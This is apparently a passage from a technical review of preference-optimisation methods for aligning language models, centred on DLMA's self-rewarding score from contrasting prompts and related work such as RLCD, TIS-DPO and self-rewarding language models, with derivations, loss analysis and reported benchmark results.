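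The γ-PO paper also argues that its offsets amount to label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with softer labels for ambiguous pairs. But the derivation only sets the values of the two losses equal at one point, so their gradients and optima can still differ. A soft label has a finite optimum, while γ-PO with a given offset keeps pushing the gap upwards. The formula for the smoothing rate can also give negative values, which make no sense for a share of wrong labels. When the policy already ranks a pair correctly, the rate has the same sign as the change in the offset, so it is negative when γ-PO lowers the offset for an ambiguous pair.

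A small reward gap is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the label is doubtful or that the policy hasn't yet learned a correct but difficult preference. AMaPO, which also uses an offset for each pair, does the opposite and gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The two approaches suit different data, since a wrongly ranked pair should get less weight if its label is wrong and more if its label is right.

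β-DPO uses reward gaps to adjust β from batch to batch, and it shows how unstable such feedback can be. In the γ-PO paper, it slightly outperformed DPO with Llama 3 8B, by 48.2% to 46.8% on AlpacaEval. In the UNM-DPO paper's rerun with Llama 3.1 8B, it won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO, and its responses were more than twice as long. That looks like a failed run, since the same method won 57.6% on a different data set with the 1-billion-parameter model.

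Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) computes a multiplier from the policy instead. It gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to write, so that training on a fixed data set is more like training on fresh samples from that policy. This multiplier doesn't measure which response is better or by how much. An offset can also come from preferences over preferences, where an annotator or a model compares two pairs and judges which shows the stronger preference. This avoids asking for a numerical score, since annotators may use the scale differently.

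## A self-rewarding score from two contrasting prompts

Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA) also takes its score from the model being trained, but it needs no human preference labels and computes every score before training starts. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each query under two opposite instructions, then measured how much the choice of instruction changed each answer's probability. The method builds on context distillation and RLCD, two earlier ways of training a model on its own prompted behaviour.

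### Context distillation and RLCD

A prompt can make a model more helpful or less harmful, but it takes up part of the context window and costs computation on every request. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains the effect of the prompt into the model's parameters. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ the text that follows, training minimises

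$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X \mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X)\big)$$

so the model without the prompt comes to behave like the model with it. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have this effect, because it would only teach the model to produce text that resembles the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the idea to any pair of teacher and student prompts. The teacher prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning, for example, while the student learns to give the final answer directly. These methods train on the teacher's text, so the student gets no practice in continuing from its own. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) therefore trains on the student's own samples.

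Context distillation uses only the desired behaviour. Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD) (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) adds a negative prompt. For each query, the model writes one response under a positive prompt $p_+$, which might ask for a harmless response, and another under a negative prompt $p_-$, which asks for a harmful one. RLCD labels the response to $p_+$ as chosen without evaluating either response. A preference model trained on these pairs then supplies the reward for PPO.

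Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the responses don't differ in unrelated ways. They think the second rule is often more worth working on.

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RLCD's preference model agreed with human harmlessness labels 52.4% of the time. A preference model trained on the same model's written judgements agreed only 35.6% of the time, worse than chance. On helpfulness, they agreed with human labels 64.4% and 60.6% of the time, respectively. The researchers also had the model relabel the RLCD pairs using written judgements. With pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task,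 but with pairs from a 30-billion-parameter model, it preferred that policy in only 36% to 55%. Labelling by prompt was therefore mainly useful when the model was a poor judge.

The response written under $p_+$ is not always the better one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt, the model suggested telling the person you never loved them, while under the negative prompt it suggested cutting onions. RLCD would train on this pair with the wrong label, and DLMA adds a score to detect such cases.

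### How DLMA scores a pair

DLMA generates its pairs as RLCD does and, in the main experiments, with the same prompts. For harmlessness, $p_+$ asks for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and $p_-$ for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". For helpfulness, the prompts ask for a helpful or an unhelpful response. Let $a_1$ be the response to query $x$ written under $p_+$, and $a_2$ the one written under $p_-$. The model then computes the probability of each response under both prompts, and the self-rewarding score is

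$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, x)}$$

Suppose a pair has these log-probabilities:

| Response | Under p+ | Under p− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, written under p+ | −60 | −72 | 12 |
| a2, written under p− | −95 | −84 | −11 |

The score is 12 − (−11) = 23. A positive score means switching from the negative to the positive prompt favours $a_1$ over $a_2$. In the onion example, the score was −6.0, so it correctly favoured the response written under the negative prompt.

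The formula has the same form as the reward gap in DPO. If the policy is the model under $p_+$, the reference model is the same model under $p_-$, and β is 1, then $R$ equals $m$. The two differ by prompt instead of by training. As with DPO's implicit reward, this form doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate.

If one response came from each prompt and both orders are equally likely beforehand, $R$ is exactly the log-odds that $a_1$ came from $p_+$ and $a_2$ from $p_-$, rather than the reverse. A score of 23 means the first order is about ten billion times as likely as the second. When $a_1$ is in fact generated from $p_+$ and $a_2$ from $p_-$, the average score therefore cannot be negative, even if the two prompts produce equally good responses in different styles. The score measures quality only to the extent that the responses' quality depends on the prompt.

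### The argument for the score

Liu and colleagues derive the score from a hypothesis about single tokens. For an attribute such as harmlessness, they assume that there are two prompts for which

$$P(a_{\le i} \text{ beats } a_{<i}) = P(a_i \text{ under } p_+ \text{ beats } a_i \text{ under } p_-)$$

The left side is the probability that adding token $a_i$ improves the response so far. The right side is the probability that the token scores higher under the positive prompt than under the negative one.

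The next step applies the Bradley–Terry model to both sides. On the left, the two partial responses have rewards $r(x, a_{\le i})$ and $r(x, a_{<i})$. On the right, the strengths are the token's probabilities under the two prompts. Setting the odds equal and taking logarithms gives

$$r(x, a_{\le i}) - r(x, a_{<i}) = \log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid p_+, x, a_{<i})}{\pi(a_i \mid p_-, x, a_{<i})}$$

In the paper's example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the response so far is "That is". Suppose the next token is "not", with a probability of 0.3 under $p_+$ and 0.1 under $p_-$. If the two prompts were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this token came from the positive prompt is 0.75. Adding the token raises the reward by log 3, or about 1.1.

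Summing over all tokens cancels the rewards of the intermediate partial responses, leaving the reward of the full response minus that of an empty one. This difference equals $\log \pi(a \mid p_+, x) - \log \pi(a \mid p_-, x)$. The reward of the empty response is unknown, but it is the same for both responses to a query. Subtracting one response's total from the other's therefore cancels it, much as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO, and leaves $R = r(x, a_1) - r(x, a_2)$.

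The algebra is correct, but the hypothesis already contains almost all of the conclusion. Using a token's probabilities under two prompts as Bradley–Terry strengths is a choice, because those probabilities are not the outcome of a contest. Given that choice, the hypothesis is that each token's log-ratio equals its gain in reward, and the remaining steps only add up the gains.

DPO's derivation shows that, with the $p_-$ model as the reference model and β = 1, the best policy for any reward has log-ratios that match the reward up to a constant. DLMA also assumes that a short written prompt makes the model follow this policy, which is a strong assumption and unlikely to hold exactly. Even in the paper's example, "That is not" could continue as advice to calm down or as "That is not surprising, given how teachers behave", so whether the token improves the response depends on what comes later.

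Liu and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may be a little strong". They expect the hypothesis to hold for text the model wrote itself, because such responses differ mainly in the attribute. Text from other sources can differ in many ways, which makes suitable prompts hard to find.

### Agreement with GPT-4 and people

The researchers tested the score on response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, and on pairs that the model had generated under the two prompts. They counted the score as correct if its sign matched the preference of GPT-4 or of human annotators. For the self-generated pairs, the human labels cover 1,000 samples. For comparison, the researchers had language models judge the same kinds of pairs in words.

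| Judge | Existing text, GPT-4 | Existing text, people | Self-generated, GPT-4 | Self-generated, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, in words | 51.8% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, in words | 55.6% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, in words | 64.8% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, score | 53.8% | 51.0% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, score | 54.4% | 53.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% |

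On self-generated pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's score was far more accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model's written judgements, but on existing text it was close to chance. The self-generated pairs were not simply easier, since the larger model's judgements agreed with GPT-4 equally often on both sets. The failure on existing text is also evidence against the general hypothesis that each token's log-ratio equals its gain in reward, because if that were true, the score would work no matter who had written the text.

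The table omits the simplest rule, always preferring the response written under $p_+$. Most of the self-generated pairs had positive scores, so the score and this rule usually agree. Much of the 77% to 82% accuracy may therefore come from DLMA's use of contrasting prompts to generate the pairs, as in RLCD, rather than from the score.

A better test of the score is whether its size predicts how often the $p_+$ response wins. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred that response 35% of the time when the score was between 0 and 10, and 80% of the time when it was above 30. (These win rates look too low for an overall agreement of 77.4%, but ties probably count as failures here and are left out of the agreement test.) The researchers also scored pairs in which the model had written both responses under the same prompt, so the score could not benefit from the way the pair was made. The win rate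 still rose with the score. On the data set's existing responses, the win rate was about the same at every score. The score therefore contains some information about the quality of the model's own text.

The score is too large to be a reward gap in Bradley–Terry units, although the derivation implies that it should be one. A gap of 10 would mean the better response wins 99.995% of the time. A win rate of 80% corresponds to a gap of only 1.4, or at most 2.2 if all the other pairs were ties and each counted as half a win. Scores above 30 are therefore more than ten times too large, and anyone who puts $R$ into a training loss has to scale it down.

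### What the score cannot see

The score measures only the difference between a response's log-probabilities under the two prompts. If a wrong date in the response has a log-probability of −8 under both prompts, it adds −8 − (−8) = 0 to the score. With prompts about harmlessness, a correct answer and a false one can get the same score if they are equally polite and lawful.

The score can also pick up differences unrelated to the attribute. Two examples in the DLMA paper have high scores of 29.9 and 50.2. In both, the response written under the negative prompt is clearly the more harmful one, because it suggests spreading rumours in one case and humiliating someone in the other. But these two responses also talk about "generating content", which closely resembles the wording of one of the paper's negative prompts, where the model is told it is "able to generate any kind of content". If that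 prompt produced these examples, the repeated words would be much more likely under it than under the positive prompt, and would raise the score whether or not they were harmful.

This problem is the reason for RLCD's rule about similar wording. Liu and colleagues also tried a pair of prompts that breaks the rule, in which $p_+$ is a ten-point list of safety principles and $p_-$ is a short instruction to be helpful and detailed. They report similar effects but give no figures for this pair. This contrast could lower a response's score for being detailed.

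Like DPO's reward gap, the score is a sum over tokens, so small differences add up in long responses. If the log-ratio between the two prompts averages only 0.1 per token of $a_1$, 300 tokens contribute 30 to the score. A score above 30 can therefore come from two long responses that differ slightly in tone, or from two short responses, one of them dangerous.

### Later uses of prompt contrasts

*On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) distinguishes two uses of contrasting prompts. Contrastive prompting generates pairs of responses, as in RLCD, while contrastive scoring compares the probabilities of a given text under the two prompts, as in DLMA's second step. The paper suggests that probabilities may give a finer signal than a written grade because they respond to small changes in the prompt.

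Several methods vary the contrast used to generate the pairs. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) asks the current policy for one response that deserves 10 out of 10 and one that deserves a lower score. *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses DPO to train on pairs in which one response is written for the correct prompt or user context and the other for a random one. This rewards responses that depend on the user's situation, without anyone having to name a quality such as harmlessness. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) contrasts probabilities instead. It samples responses under different sets of written principles and trains the model so that each response is most likely under the principles that produced it. This nearly makes the origin of a response the training target.

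The contrast can also weight individual tokens. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a paper by much of the DLMA team, gives each token of the chosen response a weight that rises with its log-ratio between the two prompts, from about 0.6 to 4.5. In the rejected response, the weight falls as the log-ratio rises. On existing preference data, these weights did not help Mistral 7B. A safety classifier rated 80.1% of its responses as safe on one data set, compared with 81.2% for plain DPO, and 61.8% on another, compared with 63.3%. (The paper's Llama 2 figures for this version match those of another method on every measure except the win rate, so they may be a copying error.) When Llama 2 7B instead trained on pairs it had generated under contrasting prompts, the weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% with plain DPO to 68.3%, compared with 57.8% for RLCD.

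These results fit DLMA's finding that prompt contrasts work mainly on a model's own text. But in both settings, weights from two models trained with DPO in opposite directions worked better than weights from prompts. The researchers did not try the prompt version on summarisation, because they found it hard to write contrasting prompts for it.

The most active recent work gives the model a hint instead of an instruction. In on-policy self-distillation, as described in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes a solution to a problem, and the teacher, which also has the correct solution in its context, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Kara and Ersoy (2026) point out in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that a reference solution is phrased differently from the student's, so it creates pressure to change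 every token, even in correct steps. When they replaced the reference solution with a critique that followed the student's steps, accuracy rose by 5.27 percentage points.

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the first author of the DLMA paper, measured which tokens such a hint affects. In mathematics problems, adding the correct solution changed the log-probability of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by 0.263 on average, compared with 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. Under DLMA's token-level hypothesis, a word that makes the answer neither better nor worse should have the same probability in both contexts. The measurement compares a hint with no hint, so it does not test DLMA's prompts directly, but it shows how strongly a change of context can affect the probability of style tokens.

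Their remedy is to compare a correct hint with a wrong one taken from the model's own failed attempts. Both hints use the same template, which labels even the wrong solution "correct final answer", so any change in style that both hints cause tends to cancel. For each token, the signal is its log-probability with the correct hint minus the log of its average probability over several wrong hints. This is the token-level form of the DLMA contrast, with hints in place of instructions.

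The reward here comes from an automatic check of the final answer, not from the contrast. The check determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely, and the contrast only adjusts how strongly the update affects certain tokens. Average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was as follows.

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.0% | 63.1% |
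| With a correct hint only | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| With correct and wrong hints | 78.4% | 68.2% |

The extra signal made the model worse than GRPO alone when the wrong hints were left out. With the hints included, the model beat GRPO by 5.1 percentage points on logic puzzles but only 1.4 on mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.3 and 0.5 points.

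## The DPO loss with a self-rewarding score

DLMA scores every pair before training, then subtracts a scaled version of the score from the reward gap in the DPO loss. Pairs with high scores keep a strong influence on the policy for longer than in plain DPO, while pairs with negative scores have little influence from the start. Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The score improved the results, but less than generating the pairs with contrasting prompts did.

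### The loss and its settings

DLMA always treats $a_1$, written under the positive prompt, as the chosen response and $a_2$, written under the negative prompt, as the rejected one, whatever the score. With $h$ for the log-ratio of $a_1$ minus that of $a_2$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \beta_1\,\mathrm{clamp}(R, -40, 40)\big), \qquad m = \beta h$$

with β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.2. (The equation in the DLMA paper closes the sigmoid's bracket too early, after the term for $a_1$. Liu and colleagues give the correct form in their later TIS-DPO paper.)

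The reward gap $m$ is the same as in plain DPO. The policy and the reference model are conditioned only on the query, so the two prompts affect training only through the responses and the score. $R$ stays constant during training, so the offset changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

The coefficient β₁ scales the score down to the size of a reward gap, so a score of 30 becomes an offset of 6. This is still a large reward gap, corresponding to a win rate of 99.8%, compared with GPT-4's 80% for scores above 30.

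The clamp limits scores to between −40 and 40, which keeps the offset between −8 and 8. When the score is 0, the pair's loss is the same as in plain DPO. ODPO's logarithmic offset, by contrast, gives near-ties almost no weight.

### How the score changes a pair's influence

The gradient weight of a pair is $\sigma(0.2R - m)$, with the clamped score in place of $R$. At the start of training, $m$ and $h$ are 0, so only the score determines the weight.

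| Score R | Offset | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 20 | Weight at h = 60 | h at which the weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 10 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 50, clamped to 40 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 80 |

At first, moderate and very high scores get nearly the same weight, because the weight cannot exceed 1 and a score of 15 already gives 0.95. The difference grows as training proceeds. At $h = 40$, a pair with a score of 30 has about 19 times the weight of a pair with a score of 5.

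A pair's weight falls to 0.5 when $m$ equals the offset. Since β₁ is twice β, this happens at $h = 2R$, or 60 for a score of 30. The score is a difference of log-ratios between the model under the positive prompt and the same model under the negative one. If the unprompted model's log-probabilities lie halfway between those under the two prompts, adding the positive prompt changes the difference in log-probability between the pair's responses by $R/2$. Training would have to change that difference by four times as much before the weight dropped to 0.5.

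The offset also speeds up training on high-scoring pairs. Suppose $h$ grows at a rate proportional to the gradient weight. A pair with a score of 30 then reaches $h = 20$ about four times as fast as in plain DPO, and $h = 60$ about 58 times as fast. A pair with a score of −10 takes about six times as long as in plain DPO to reach $h = 20$.

A negative score reduces a pair's influence but does not reverse its label. The onion example has a score of −6.0, which gives an offset of −1.2 and an initial weight of 0.23. The update therefore still favours the worse response, though less strongly than in plain DPO. Swapping the two responses would also flip the sign of the score, and the update would then favour the better response with an initial weight of 0.77.

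The clamp has little effect early in training. In one of the paper's examples, a score of 50.2 gives an offset of 10.04 without the clamp and 8 with it, but the initial weight is above 0.999 in both cases. The clamp matters only once $m$ approaches 8, or $h$ approaches 80. As with any finite offset, the loss with the clamped offset has no finite optimum.

For high-scoring pairs, the weight therefore stays close to 1 for much of training. This resembles the constant weight in Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline, which produced meaningless text. DLMA seems to have avoided this, perhaps because of its low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to measure the perplexity of the models' responses, which is lower for more predictable text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 2.41 to 2.23 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the other two test sets it rose slightly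 from 2.17, to 2.21 on one and 2.19 on the other. Repetitive text is also predictable, so we can't rule out some loss of variety from these figures.

### Comparisons without human preference labels

Before alignment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses. They then trained with DLMA for three epochs, which took under 8 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless test sets for harmlessness and HH-Helpful for helpfulness. The two HH sets are parts of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

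For each test set, the models answered 2,000 prompts and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. Equal ratings counted as ties. In one example, a user asked for help stealing a Christmas tree. The starting model recommended wearing gloves and waiting until dark, and got a rating of 1. The DLMA model suggested buying a tree and got a 9. When another user asked how to tell whether a shop has security cameras, both models got a 10.

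The baselines for DLMA were context distillation, RLCD and RLAIF, in which the model judged its own responses in words. The table shows DLMA's win and loss percentages.

| Opponent | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B starting model | 55–8 | 58–19 | 46–15 |
| 7B RLAIF | 56–8 | 59–21 | 48–14 |
| 7B context distillation | 42–15 | 51–22 | 43–18 |
| 7B RLCD | 43–25 | 41–27 | 39–21 |
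| 13B starting model | 57–8 | 60–15 | 52–14 |
| 13B RLAIF | 55–11 | 52–14 | 47–18 |
| 13B context distillation | 49–16 | 55–16 | 46–21 |
| 13B RLCD | 43–24 | 49–20 | 41–20 |

(Two of the 13B results contain a misprint. With ties included, the percentages add up to 110 for context distillation on PKU-SafeRLHF and to 90 for RLCD on HH-Harmless.)

DLMA won every comparison by a clear margin, but the RLAIF baseline was weak. At 7 billion parameters, DLMA beat RLAIF by about as much as it beat the starting model, so RLAIF had barely improved that model. This is consistent with the model's poor written judgements. A stronger model would judge better, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DLMA's advantage over RLAIF might not hold for larger models.

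RLCD is the most informative baseline because it generates pairs with the same prompts. But it lacks the self-rewarding score and uses PPO instead of DPO, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The researchers also scored the responses with Beaver-7B-Cost, a public model that gives lower scores to less harmful text.

| Method | 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7B, HH-Harmless | 13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 13B, HH-Harmless |
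|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.28 | 9.75 | 6.05 | 10.04 |
| RLAIF | 6.12 | 9.39 | 5.13 | 8.32 |
| Context distillation | 3.58 | 5.45 | 0.04 | 4.15 |
| RLCD | 3.32 | 5.04 | −0.14 | 3.89 |
| DLMA | 1.92 | 4.69 | −1.11 | 3.25 |

The order is the same in every column of the table, which supports GPT-4's verdicts. Context distillation, a simpler method that trains only on the responses written under the positive prompt, produced between 62% and 87% of DLMA's total reduction in the cost score. DLMA improved on RLCD by 0.35 to 1.40 points.

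GPT-4 was a reasonable judge of the kind of text in these tests. Its preferences matched those of human annotators on 87.4% of the pairs that the model had written under the two prompts. However, GPT-4 was also told to rate the level of detail, which may have favoured longer answers. DLMA could encourage longer answers too, because they can get large offsets.

### Comparisons with human labels and with the prompt itself

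The abstract of the DLMA paper states that the method can surpass RLHF without human preference labels. The researchers tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF against a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with PPO on the data set's human labels. DLMA won 40% of the comparisons and lost 38%. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the result is a tie. Matching RLHF without those labels is still a good result for a model of this size.

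DLMA won 45% to 34% against DPO trained on the same human labels. DLMA used responses from the model being trained, while the responses in the human-labeled data set came from elsewhere, and DPO generally works better on a model's own responses. DLMA's advantage may therefore come more from the source of the responses than from the labels or the score.

Liu and colleagues later found the opposite order with plain DPO in the TIS-DPO paper. A safety classifier rated 74.4% of Llama 2 7B's responses as safe after DPO on human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 49.8% after DPO on pairs the model generated under contrasting prompts. That test used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and worded its contrasting prompts differently, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Still, self-generated pairs are clearly not always better than human-labelled ones.

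DLMA also beat the starting model when that model had the positive prompt in its context, by 47% to 18%. (The paper's text gives the margin as 9 points, but its table gives 29.) Context distillation could not surpass the prompted model even in theory, because it trains the unprompted model to imitate the prompted one. DLMA can surpass it because its loss also pushes the policy away from responses to the negative prompt, and continues to do so after the policy has matched the effect of the positive prompt.

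### How much the score contributes

In an ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers changed one part of DLMA at a time and compared the full method with each reduced version.

| Change to DLMA | Full method wins | Full method loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the same prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| PPO instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| No self-rewarding score | 30% | 17% | 53% |

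(The paper's text swaps the margins for PPO and for the missing score. The table labels each row, so it is probably correct.)

Removing the score made the model worse by 13 points. The standard error of this difference is about 1.5 points, so the random choice of prompts can't explain it. But each version appears to come from a single training run, and the standard error doesn't include variation between runs.

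If ties count as half a win, the full DLMA method won 56.5% of comparisons with the version without the self-rewarding score. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, models trained with the two offsets based on human strength ratings won between 50.5% and 58.1% of comparisons with plain DPO. The 58.1% came from 400 prompts, and the same model won only 54.8% on another 800. The judges and tasks differ between the papers, but DLMA's score seems to have helped about as much as the better of these offsets.

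Generating both responses from the same prompt had a larger effect, with a margin of 29 points. This change makes the responses more alike. It also means the prompts no longer indicate which response should win, so the score is the only evidence of which is better.

Replacing DPO with PPO lowered DLMA's performance by 27 points. RLCD, which also uses PPO but not the self-rewarding score, lost to DLMA by only 18 points (43% to 25%) on the same test set. If the score were the main reason for DLMA's lead over RLCD, the PPO ablation should not have done worse than RLCD. This suggests that the PPO results depended on implementation details.

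### What could explain the score's effect

Besides separating good pairs from bad ones, the offset raised the gradient weight of most pairs and kept it high for longer, because most scores on the self-generated data were positive. The DLMA policy therefore probably moved further from the reference model than the version without the score. On a harmlessness test where stronger training helps, that alone could produce some of the 13-point gain. A plain DPO run with a higher learning rate or more epochs might have achieved the same.

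Using the same offset for every pair, such as 4, would test this explanation because it strengthens the push without using the scores. Shuffling the scores among the pairs would be a closer test because it keeps their distribution but removes their connection to the responses. The DLMA paper includes neither control.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar control in the TIS-DPO paper by replacing the estimated token weights with random ones. The share of safe responses fell to 21%, compared with 74.9% for equal weights and 96.7% for the estimated weights. The estimated weights came from two models trained with DPO in opposite directions, so the result supports token weights from trained models but not the prompt-based score in DLMA.

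Removing pairs with negative scores, or swapping their labels, would also be an informative baseline. If either performed as well as the full method, only the sign of the score would matter.

### Settings that remain untested

Liu and colleagues report a single setting for β₁ and for the clamp. β₁ determines how much the score affects the initial weights, and the ratio β₁/β determines how far a pair must move before its weight falls to 0.5. At β₁ = 0.02, scores of 30 and −10 give initial weights of 0.65 and 0.45, which is close to plain DPO. At β₁ = 1, scores of 5 and −5 give 0.993 and 0.007, so the offset initially comes close to filtering out pairs with negative scores. Comparing several values of β₁ would show whether DLMA benefits from weighting pairs by score or just from filtering them.

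Changing β without changing β₁ would also change the method. At β = 0.05 with β₁ still 0.2, a pair with a score of 30 would need $h = 120$ to reach a weight of 0.5. SimPO's margin depends on β in a similar way, and *ξ-DPO* is designed to avoid this dependence.

The nearest evidence on the clamp comes from the TIS-DPO paper, which varied the limits on each token's log-ratio. Results changed little as the limits widened from −0.5 and 1.5, the narrowest tested, to −2 and 4, but the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 91.8% at −4 and 8. TIS-DPO exponentiates the log-ratio, so a token at the upper limit of 8 has a weight of almost 3,000. DLMA's gradient weight can't exceed 1, so its clamp probably matters less.

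The paper also doesn't compare the offset with a multiplier or a soft label. With a soft label of $\sigma(0.2R)$, a score of −10 gives $a_1$ a probability of 0.12 of being better, so the initial update would favour $a_2$ with a weight of 0.38. The offset would still favour $a_1$, with a weight of 0.12. For a score of 30, the soft label is 0.998, which is almost plain DPO. The soft label would correct pairs for which the prompts seem to have produced the wrong label, while the offset mainly gives more weight to pairs that already have a clear winner. Which is better depends on how often negative scores are right.

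### Repeated rounds and other models

The researchers also repeated DLMA, starting each round from the previous round's model. The table gives each new model's wins and losses against the previous one.

| Round | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55–8 | 58–19 |
| Second | 33–23 | 35–29 |
| Third | 21–18 | 17–14 |

The average margin fell from 43 points to 8 and then to 3, and by the third round most comparisons were ties. This is probably because the model increasingly gives harmless answers without a prompt, so the positive prompt makes less difference. GPT-4's ratings may also have already been close to the maximum.

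DLMA improved Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B by about as much as it improved Llama 2 7B. The margins over the starting models were 26 to 39 points for Mistral and 28 to 36 for Falcon. The method therefore isn't specific to Llama 2, but these tests didn't include a version without the self-rewarding score, so they don't show whether the score helps on other models.

### Later work

No independent replication of the DLMA results seems to exist. The researchers published their code, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed it with two stars and no forks in October 2024. The TIS-DPO paper describes DLMA but does not test it, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

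*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* selects training pairs by the distance between a pair's current implicit reward gap and a target gap. If the target is the offset, this is $\Delta - m$, and DLMA's gradient weight is the sigmoid of the same difference. Selecting pairs this way worked better than existing measures with several base models and training objectives. This suggests that the difference between a score and the current gap is useful, but it doesn't show that a score from two prompts is a good target.

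*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses scores in nearly the opposite way. It trains a reward model to estimate the gap for each pair, then uses a multiplier to strengthen pairs with a small gap and weaken pairs with a large one, whereas DLMA strengthens the pairs with the largest scores. As with γ-PO and AMaPO, which approach is better depends on how reliable the labels are, and DLMA's labels come from the prompts alone.

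## Other scores a model can give itself

DLMA scores a response by comparing its probability under two prompts. A model can also write a grade for each response, compare a response's probability before and after an earlier DPO round, or check how often its samples reach the same answer.

| Score | Source of the score | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Written grade | Text the model writes when it judges a response | A model that can judge |
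| Implicit reward | Log-probabilities of the response under two versions of the model | An earlier DPO round on labelled pairs |
| Agreement | Final answers of many samples | Questions with answers that a program can compare |

Most of the methods below use the score only to decide which response is chosen and which is rejected, and then train with the plain DPO loss. They also repeat the process, so each new model supplies both the responses and the scores for the next round.

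### Written grades

Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 instructions with good responses, and on examples of graded responses. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four responses and graded each one out of 5. The rubric gives one point for a relevant response, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. They paired the response with the highest average grade, as the chosen response, with the lowest-graded one, as the rejected response. Training on these pairs with DPO produced the model for the next round.

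Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%, ahead of a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%. The average response also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the win rates aren't corrected for length, so part of the gain may come from longer answers.

Grades determine which responses form a pair, but they do not enter the loss. Suppose one pair has grades of 5 and 1, and another has grades of 4.2 and 4.0. At the start of training, the second pair counts as much as the first, although a small grading error would reverse its preference label.

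Results for smaller models conflict. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found that training on written grades made models of about 7 billion parameters worse from the first round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 8.7% to 19.9% over four rounds. They had first trained it on 1,871 grading examples checked with GPT-4o, which may have made it a better judge. The tests also differed, as *CREAM* measured accuracy on reasoning and school mathematics rather than chat quality.

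### The implicit reward of an earlier DPO round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the implicit reward left by one round of DPO to label new pairs for the next. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses per prompt from the current model $\pi_t$ and scores each one as

$$\beta\big[\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha |y|$$

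where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model before the last DPO round and $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring one the rejected one, and $\pi_t$ serves as the reference model for the next round.

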